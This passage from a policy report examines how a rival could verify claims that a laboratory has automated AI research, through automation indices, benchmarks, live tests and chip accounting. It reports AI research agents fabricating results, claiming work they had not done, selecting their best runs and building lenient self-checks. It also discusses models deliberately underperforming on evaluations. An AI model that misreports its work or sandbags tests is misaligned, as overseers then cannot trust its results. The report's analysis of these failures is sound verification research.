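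Some of the rapid rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the scale. If many tasks were just below AL4 in the winter, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all to AL4 at once. Later readings should help to settle this. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly. A regular series is harder to manipulate than a single figure if the company keeps its method fixed or publishes old and new versions side by side. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company.

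### Anthropic's tests of research skill

The index describes how Anthropic works. In its June 2026 essay, the source of the earlier figure on merged code, Anthropic also reported what its models can do on three kinds of research problem, each leaving more to the model's judgement than the last.

The most tightly specified measure is a programming exercise that Anthropic repeats for every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results are hard to dispute because anyone can time the code. But the test is narrow, since making one program 52 times as fast does not make research 52 times as fast,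 and progress on most research problems can't be measured with a timer.

Another experiment gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the fraction of a performance gap that the researchers manage to close:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the measured gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

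This is the strongest of Anthropic's results, since the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A clear numerical score also suits agents, because they can try many ideas and keep whatever raises it. The agents in the six-day experiment described earlier had no such score and made no substantial progress. The two experiments used different models and problems, so the comparison is only suggestive. A verifier who sees a result like 97% against 23% should ask who wrote the scoring rubric and whether the agents could see it.

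The last test comes closest to measuring research judgement. Anthropic looked through real sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

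Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, so a score of 51% does not mean that Opus 4.5 had matched the researchers. The company says this is not a like-for-like comparison. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points.

The judge may also be biased, because it had information that the human's step had led to a detour, and it may favour suggestions that read like its own. If that preference is stronger for newer models, which resemble the judge more closely, it could also account for some of the improvement. To check for bias, the laboratory could add moments at which the researcher chose well and have human experts judge a sample without knowing who made each suggestion. If the Claude judge favoured Claude where the experts favoured the researcher, the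 score would need correcting.

### What else could be measured

Neither company has published everything that would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics, some of which mainly track whether people can still oversee the research. The metrics below bear most directly on whether a laboratory has automated its work.

| Metric | What it measures | How it can mislead | Can an outsider estimate it? |
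|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | What a model can do alone on set tasks | Answers leak into training data; real projects are messier | Yes for released models, no for hidden ones |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are | Yes for released models, at considerable cost |
| Compute efficiency | How much less compute reaches the same score | Does not show whether AI caused the gain | Roughly, from published models |
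| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think they work | People misjudge their own speed | Only with staff cooperation |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI shapes research plans and training runs | Staff may play it down; the decisions may be bad | No |
| Researchers' time | Shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Misses time spent thinking away from a screen | No |
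| Headcount | Whether fewer researchers do the same work | Hiring also follows funding and strategy | Roughly, from public profiles |
| Distribution of compute | Share going to internal agents | Companies categorise uses differently | Very roughly, from spending |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a share of research spending | Changes with chip prices and large training runs | Only if the company itemises its spending |
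| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the rules | No |

Benchmarks are the easiest of these to obtain, but they are becoming less useful because models quickly reach the top score on a fixed test, after which scores no longer show which system is better. METR said that Mythos Preview, which could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, was already near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

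Trials that compare people alone, AI alone, and mixed teams are more revealing. Researchers would give all three the same problems and set fixed rules for how people and AI work together in the mixed teams. If the mixed teams do much better than AI alone, people are still contributing something, and a claim of full autonomy is probably false for that kind of work. If they do no better, the claim gains support. The rules matter because a person who may only approve or reject the AI's output contributes differently from one who can take over half the task.

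Headcount is an unreliable measure of automation, although a foreign government can count researchers from public profiles without anyone's permission. The number may rise as automation spreads, because as long as some parts of research still need people, AI makes each person more productive and so more worth hiring. A laboratory may therefore still be recruiting heavily after it has automated most of its work, and it may cut staff only because it is short of money.

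Capital share is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a laboratory spends $7 billion on compute for research and $3 billion on everything else, a capital share of 70%. If chip prices rise by 20% and nothing else changes, the share goes up to about 74%, although AI does no more of the research. Chan and colleagues suggest combining capital share with the distribution of compute, which would show whether the extra money went to training runs or to agents. Comparing the compute used by internal agents with the compute serving customers would also help, since a growing company needs more of both.

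Companies tend to guard the most informative metrics most closely. A laboratory will publish strong benchmark results to attract customers and recruits, and may omit weak ones. A breakdown of its compute use would show competitors what it is working on, and in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing even the compute used for their main training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. That would help a government understand its own companies, but an industry total would be of little use to a rival assessing one laboratory.

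Chan and colleagues also warn that many of these metrics detect automation only after it has happened. A verifier relying on them might not learn that a laboratory had automated its research until months later.

### Why more activity may not mean faster progress

Even perfectly accurate figures on agents' work would not show that a laboratory is advancing faster. The usual way to see why is Amdahl's law, the rule behind one of the four pictures from the CSET workshop. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole process speeds up by

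1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into this limit, with the time people needed to review code becoming the constraint once Claude was writing most of it.

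By the same formula, a small rise in automation can allow a much larger speedup once AI does most of the work. If AI handles 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% limits the overall speedup to tenfold. At 99%, the limit is a hundredfold. An automation index would rise by only nine points between the two, so the most strategically important change could look minor. A verifier should therefore give at least as much attention to which tasks still need people as to the overall percentage.

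Growth in compute also makes it harder to tell how much agents speed up research. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 and rose along with the use of its coding agent, Codex. It also noted that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without agents. Attributing the increase to agents would require comparing teams that had the same compute but adopted agents at different times, or restricting some teams' agents at random. Few laboratories would want to impose such restrictions, because they would slow down their own staff.

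The easiest alternative is to ask the staff. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic found large gains plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The experiment still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed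 them down, even when they have just done the work.

METR announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design of these experiments. Programmers had become reluctant to take on tasks they might have to do without AI, so the tasks left in the study tended to be those where AI helped least. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find anyone willing to work without them, and an outside verifier would face the same difficulty at a laboratory.

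Surveys have weaknesses too. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey on model use provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic had framed them. METR also objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before research was fully automated.

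The latest result is METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, published in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and based on internal company data that METR studied between August and October 2026. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

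That estimate measures acceleration directly, but it depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. This contribution is far below the fourfold gain that staff reported, as one would expect if bottlenecks absorb much of what individuals save, though the two figures also measure different things.

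*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and the private version it gave METR. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

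Neither statement was necessarily false, but a factor of two matters for Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Verifiers should check a self-reported figure especially carefully when it falls just on the side of a limit that suits the laboratory.

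### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Each laboratory measures automation in its own way, so a single number that all of them could report would be useful. In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only once adequate safeguards exist. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

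Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage token by token and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. With N tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Engineers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

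Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the exchange of data and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, its main training run.

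However, Kaplan thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It is easy to game, and it describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity but differ greatly in their ability to do research. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which improves models in ways perplexity does not measure.

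A laboratory that wanted to exaggerate its capability could train its model on the test passages, which would lower the model's perplexity without making it better at research. A laboratory that wanted to stay under a limit could submit an older model or one it had deliberately left unfinished. Even without cheating, per-token scores can mislead, because models divide text into tokens of different lengths, and a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Measuring the loss per character removes that problem.

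A verifier could prevent some cheating by choosing fresh text after the claimant has committed to a model for testing. The result would then fairly measure how well that model predicts text. It could reveal a large advance in pretraining, but not whether people or agents did the research behind it.

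## Demonstrations before outside observers

A claimant can also ask outsiders to judge its system by what it produces, without showing them internal records or model weights. The easiest way is to publish a result that people had tried and failed to get, but it is more convincing to let the verifier set the problems and watch the system work on them.

### Proofs and algorithms

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated algorithms for two very common computing tasks: multiplying whole numbers, and computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that both take very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the size of the input. Mathematicians had widely believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication, according to David Harvey's note on the new algorithm.

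On 24 November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform can be computed in about n√(log n) operations, and no fewer, in a standard mathematical model of computation. For a million inputs, log n (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the count falls from roughly 20 million operations to 4.5 million. Such formulas leave out constant factors, which could cancel the saving on inputs of practical size, so timing the code may be a poor check and a proof is a better one.

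Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI's result has a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks that every line of a Lean proof follows from earlier lines. A rival's mathematicians can run that program themselves, so they don't have to trust OpenAI, but they must still check that the theorem in the file is the one announced.

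A proof, like any finished output, does not show how much people contributed. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had human help with its December result, a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which is a set of number theory predictions from the 1980s. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them. Computers checked the main theorems. But "guided" could mean anything from choosing the problem to supplying the decisive step.

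When an AI is said to have solved a hard problem, the difficulty is some evidence against hidden human help, because a laboratory faking the result would need mathematicians who could solve what everyone else could not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a full year was four. Secret human talent cannot plausibly explain a jump of that size, so AI must be doing much of the work across the field. A verifier still cannot tell from this count how much AI contributed to any one claimant's result.

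Mathematical ability is also only indirect evidence of ability in AI research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. An agent working on a proof can find out within seconds whether an attempt has succeeded and try again, whereas an AI experiment may run for weeks and end ambiguously. A new proof therefore strongly supports the first proposition, that the system can do specified research tasks, but only when those tasks are mathematical.

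### Finished papers

A research paper is weaker evidence than a proof, because a reader cannot confirm from the text that the experiments took place. The best-known automated author, The AI Scientist from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, was the first system to produce a manuscript that passed peer review, according to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026). A paper by another system, Zochi, ranked in the top 8.2% of submissions to ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and was accepted. But peer reviewers rarely rerun experiments. When Beel and colleagues evaluated The AI Scientist independently in 2025, they found manuscripts with invented numerical results and experiments that did not support the conclusions.

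In a much larger check, Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished research directions that followed on from their own papers, and for the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. This gave them 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, with the original paper, code and data, internet access and no time limit. An AI judge then compared each of the 135 resulting papers with the agent's code and logs.

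None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done. Many had several of these faults. Only one paper was both honest and complete, and it still fell short of the scientist's standard.

The grading was strict, since a paper failed if it missed any item on the integrity list. The total also mixes strong agents with weak ones. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own score is somewhat suspect.

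In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a judge from a different company, and twice as many passed. Both judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so the ranking looks more reliable than the pass rate. The researchers also labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real numbers from the agent's own files, but from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report one model's accuracy as another's. A verifier who only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of these errors.

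Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 attempts to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that program's list, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished. An automated research agent has to check its own results, so an agent that cannot tell whether it has finished does not qualify as one, even if its paper looks good.

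The number of papers a system produces also does little to verify a claim. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated system that wrote 166 papers on 67 topics. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents a system built to record the evidence for each claim as it works, audited 75 papers and found that every competing system produced some with broken evidence. Up to 21% of the references did not exist. A claimant could generate a thousand papers and publish only the ten that hold up.

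### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One family sat next to a long array of repeated DNA. That layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system from which scientists developed gene editing. The search took about 950 agent sessions and 21.5 hours.

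The first dispute was over how much of the work people had done. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares this with two other descriptions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report divides the project into a search without human intervention and a later phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. All three could be accurate, depending on when one thinks the discovery was complete.

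The second dispute was over whether the discovery was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had not published this work but had shared its research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations, and nobody has published evidence that would settle the matter.

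Yoon and colleagues offer session transcripts as evidence that Claude noticed the repeats by examining the DNA directly. Transcripts are the right kind of evidence for the second proposition, that the system works without hidden human help. But the claimant supplied these transcripts, and even a complete one cannot show what a model learned in training.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, quotes the view that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Anthropic does not yet know what this one does.

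Outside tests can show whether a product works more easily than they can show who made it. Two external laboratories tested proteins that Anthropic said Claude had designed to bind to chosen targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The tests are good evidence about the proteins, but they could not have shown whether a human chemist had improved the designs.

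### A live test, step by step

Most of these disputes arose because the claimant chose the problem, ran the system in private and defined success afterwards. In a live test, the claimant would no longer control those choices. No two states have held such a test for AI research, so the design below is a proposal based on the weaknesses of published results.

1. **Agree on the kinds of task.** The two sides settle what counts as AI research, what counts as success and what help people may give. The tasks should cover ideas, experimental design, execution and analysis. They should include some questions with no single score to maximise, such as finding out why a training method breaks down at large scale. Otherwise the claimant could pass a test of engineering and announce that it had passed a test of research. This step gives the first proposition a definite meaning.

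2. **Draw fresh tasks by lot.** The verifier's experts write many more tasks than the test needs and keep them secret. A random draw on the day decides which ones the system gets. This supports the first proposition, because the system cannot have practised the answers, and the second, because staff cannot have prepared them.

3. **Fix the system in advance.** Before the draw, the claimant hands over a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the model and its tools, so that any later substitution would show. This supports the first proposition by tying the result to one particular system.

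4. **Close communications.** Observers disconnect the machines from outside networks, keep staff away from the terminals and record every human action, even restarting a crashed computer. This is the main support for the second proposition.

5. **Cap time and compute.** A short deadline makes it harder for hidden people to do the work, which again supports the second proposition. A limit on compute stops the claimant from buying success with an effort it could never repeat. The measured cost also bears on the third proposition, use at scale. If a task takes 12 chip-hours, a claimant with 20,000 chips to spare could finish 40,000 such tasks a day. Whether it actually does so is a separate matter.

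6. **Rerun the results independently.** The verifier's staff run the submitted code on their own machines and trace each important number to the run that produced it. This supports the first proposition, because the system has to deliver a result that holds up as well as a persuasive paper.

None of the steps supports the fourth proposition, that the system speeds up the claimant's own progress, because a test lasting a few hours or days cannot measure that.

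Fresh tasks are hard to supply. Unpublished research directions like those Lee and colleagues collected are ideal, but the verifier can use each one only once, and doing so gives its rival a good idea. The claimant may also suspect the verifier of setting impossible problems. One remedy is to have human experts solve a random sample beforehand, which shows that the tasks are possible and how long they take, but every extra person who sees a task could leak it.

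Cutting off communications also makes the test less realistic. Researchers constantly look things up, and Lee and colleagues gave their agents internet access because they considered it essential to research. But in a test between rivals, human experts could use an internet connection to send the system instructions. An offline library of papers and software is probably the best compromise, although the claimant could fairly complain if a task required something the library lacked.

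Both sides should choose the graders before the test, because changing the judge doubled the number of passes in the sample above. Human graders could mark a mix of the system's work and people's work without knowing which is which. Software can do part of the checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers to their source, and human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims evaluated, and most of the others were also traceable. A person should check any number that such a program cannot trace before anyone counts it as false.

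The verifier should also collect every attempt the system makes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned that they had done so. When the investigator removed the effect of this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

### How much a pass would prove

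Suppose the system succeeds on all 20 of 20 tasks drawn at random. If its true success rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is p²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

If a system succeeds in all 20 trials, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least about 86%, because a system with a lower rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. One failure in the 20 trials would reduce this lower bound to about 78%. Raising the bound to 95% would take 59 successes without a failure.

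The bound applies only to the pool from which the tasks came, and it assumes that the claimant gets one try. A system that succeeds on 80% of tasks has about a 1% chance of a perfect score, but if the claimant can find excuses to abandon nine bad tests and start again, the chance of at least one perfect score in ten rises to 11%. The two sides should therefore agree in advance that an abandoned test counts as a failure.

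The verifier can also calculate how many hidden people the claimant would need to fake a result. Suppose the verifier sets 500 tasks that would each take a specialist eight hours, for a total of 500 × 8 = 4,000 hours, and the system finishes them all in six hours. To match that, the claimant would need 4,000 / 6 ≈ 667 specialists working at once, without taking breaks or getting in each other's way. A large state might employ that many AI researchers, but it would be much harder to hide them all near a test site, connect them to the machines and give each one a suitable task within minutes.

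Grading all 500 pieces of research closely would take too long, but the verifier can combine the two calculations by picking 20 results at random after the deadline and examining only those. If all 20 are sound, the system probably completed at least 430 tasks properly, and faking that many would still take more than 570 specialists.

This argument is weaker if hidden people do only part of the work. If the system did 90% of each task and people did the other 10%, the claimant would need only 67 specialists. If each task needed half an hour of advice when the agent was stuck, 42 advisers would be enough, and their advice might be exactly the research judgement that the system lacks. The verifier can use speed and volume to rule out a secret workforce doing everything, but has to rely on closed communications to rule out a small group of advisers.

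### Existing tests of AI research

A verifier would not have to invent every task from nothing. METR's measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR has people do the tasks to see how long they take, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve. In its usual form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

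where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon has grown quickly. In early 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues in November, found that models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also found that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

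A system with a one-week horizon cannot necessarily be trusted with a week's work, and the pass mark for a live test should account for this. If b is 1, a system with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on about 83% of eight-hour tasks but has less than a 3% chance of completing 20 out of 20. A verifier who required a perfect score would therefore almost always reject a capable system. With a pass mark of 14 out of 20, the same system would pass about 96% of the time. The lower mark supports a weaker conclusion, however, because 14 successes establish a success rate of only about one half.

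The figures become less certain as models outgrow the tasks. Most tasks behind METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, with too few tasks left that the best models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so wide that it is hard to distinguish one strong model from another. METR has since added much longer tasks.

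Human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time was more robust and moved by less than 10% under every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the tenfold increase from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal ratios don't represent equal progress. The trend is therefore better evidence that AI is improving fast than any single horizon is of what one system can do.

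Public tests are also easy to prepare for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range, and their topics were public. A laboratory could train its model on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, tests research engineering more directly. It compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making training code faster. At its release, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. The scores are long out of date, but the reversal shows how much a result can depend on the time limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that RE-Bench also supplied some of the tasks for the time-horizon measurements,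 and that by January 2026 relatively few of the time-horizon tasks were still too hard for the newest models.

In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent tries to reproduce a published AI paper from scratch and is graded against a list of requirements that OpenAI drew up with the paper's authors. The best agent scored 21% when the benchmark came out in April 2025, but that score is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. PaperBench is a poor choice for testing a rival's claim because the training data of newer models may include the papers and other people's attempts to reproduce them. It also doesn't test whether an agent can choose a research question.

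Models have the most room to improve on tests in which experts judge open-ended work. No agent has yet produced a fully valid paper in *Into the Unknown*. Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. Faisal reports that in METR's November results, models did much worse on work that required judgement than on work with a checkable answer. A live test with only computer-marked tasks would be cheap and hard to dispute, but it would largely miss the part of research where a false claim of autonomy is most likely to fail.

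### Why a test sets a floor

A successful live test shows that a system can do at least what it did that day, but a failed test does not establish the limit of its ability. The software around the model may have been clumsy, the instructions unclear or the time too short. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues found that agents often stopped before they had a complete submission, so they relaunched each one up to five times. Testers who accepted the first attempt would have rated the same models as weaker. Even an unchanged model may perform better months later if someone finds a better way to use it.

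Understating capability in a demonstration is easier than overstating it. A claimant may present an older model or leave out useful tools, and a model might also underperform on purpose without being instructed to. Evaluators can look for signs of this when they have enough access. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions added to METR's confidence. This method required the developer's cooperation, which a state denying a secret programme may not give.

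A live test can do much more to confirm a claim of capability than to confirm a denial. If a capable claimant would pass a well-run test 80% of the time and a bluffer 1% of the time, a verifier who gave the claim a 25% chance after the announcement should raise that to about 96% after a pass. Now suppose that a state denies having the capability, and the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that it is lying. An honest state would certainly fail the test, and a lying one could deliberately fail it 90% of the time, so a failure lowers the verifier's estimate only from 10% to about 9%.

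## Counting chips, power and computation

Compute accounting means reconciling a site's total computing capacity with the uses its owner has declared. For example, if a state declares that it runs research agents on no more than 1,500 chips, a verifier can count the state's chips, measure their electricity use and ask what the other chips were doing. This mainly tests whether a state is using research agents at scale.

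The most detailed plan for doing this is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). They argue that chips are easier to account for than anything else a large AI project needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find. Training or running advanced AI at scale takes thousands of specialised chips for months. Compute accounting covers only the chips the claimant has declared, so finding hidden sites requires other methods.

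### The inventory

The claimant begins by listing its sites and the chips in each. Inspectors could start checking such lists immediately if the host state let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building.

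Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,500 of them elsewhere. A randomly chosen slot has a 98.5% chance of holding the right chip, so the chance that 200 random checks find no chips missing is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. This works only if the inspectors choose the slots themselves and reach them before staff can move chips.

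Serial numbers are easy to copy, so Baker and colleagues suggest identifiers that are hard to fake, together with enclosures that show whether anyone has opened them. They also suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard. Chips already in use are harder to track because nobody kept a record of them from the start, so inspectors would have to find out where they are and who owns them.

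Inspectors who sample declared chips can find that some are missing, but they won't find undeclared chips in a locked room. The International Atomic Energy Agency faces the same problem at nuclear sites, where its inspectors compare buildings with their plans, including during construction. Baker and colleagues propose doing the same at data centres. Inspectors could also check a site's power use. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need at most 140 megawatts. A site with 100,000 declared chips that regularly draws 200 megawatts must be powering something else. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, which could supply power that the meters miss.

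A power meter is much worse at finding a small discrepancy. On the same assumption, 1,500 extra chips would draw about 2 megawatts, or 1.5% of the site's total. Ordinary conditions can cause changes of that size. Meta, for example, found that its training speed for the Llama 3 model varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

### Reconciling capacity with use

The inventory shows how much computing a site could do. To estimate how much it did, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a simple formula:

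F = R × u × t × n

F is the total number of operations, R the peak rate of one chip in operations per second, u the utilisation (the fraction of that peak the chips achieve), t the number of seconds they were active and n the number of chips. The paper proposes that cloud companies calculate F for each customer and report it twice a year to the American export-control authorities or accredited auditors, with supporting billing and usage records.

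Inspectors can check R, t and n fairly well. Utilisation is much harder to check because it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the code. The operator's own software usually records it, so a dishonest operator could alter the record. A cloud company's bills are somewhat better evidence because the company and its customer have different interests, but a state laboratory may own its chips and receive no such bills.

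The verifier must also convert the declared work into operations. Engineers use two rules of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × N

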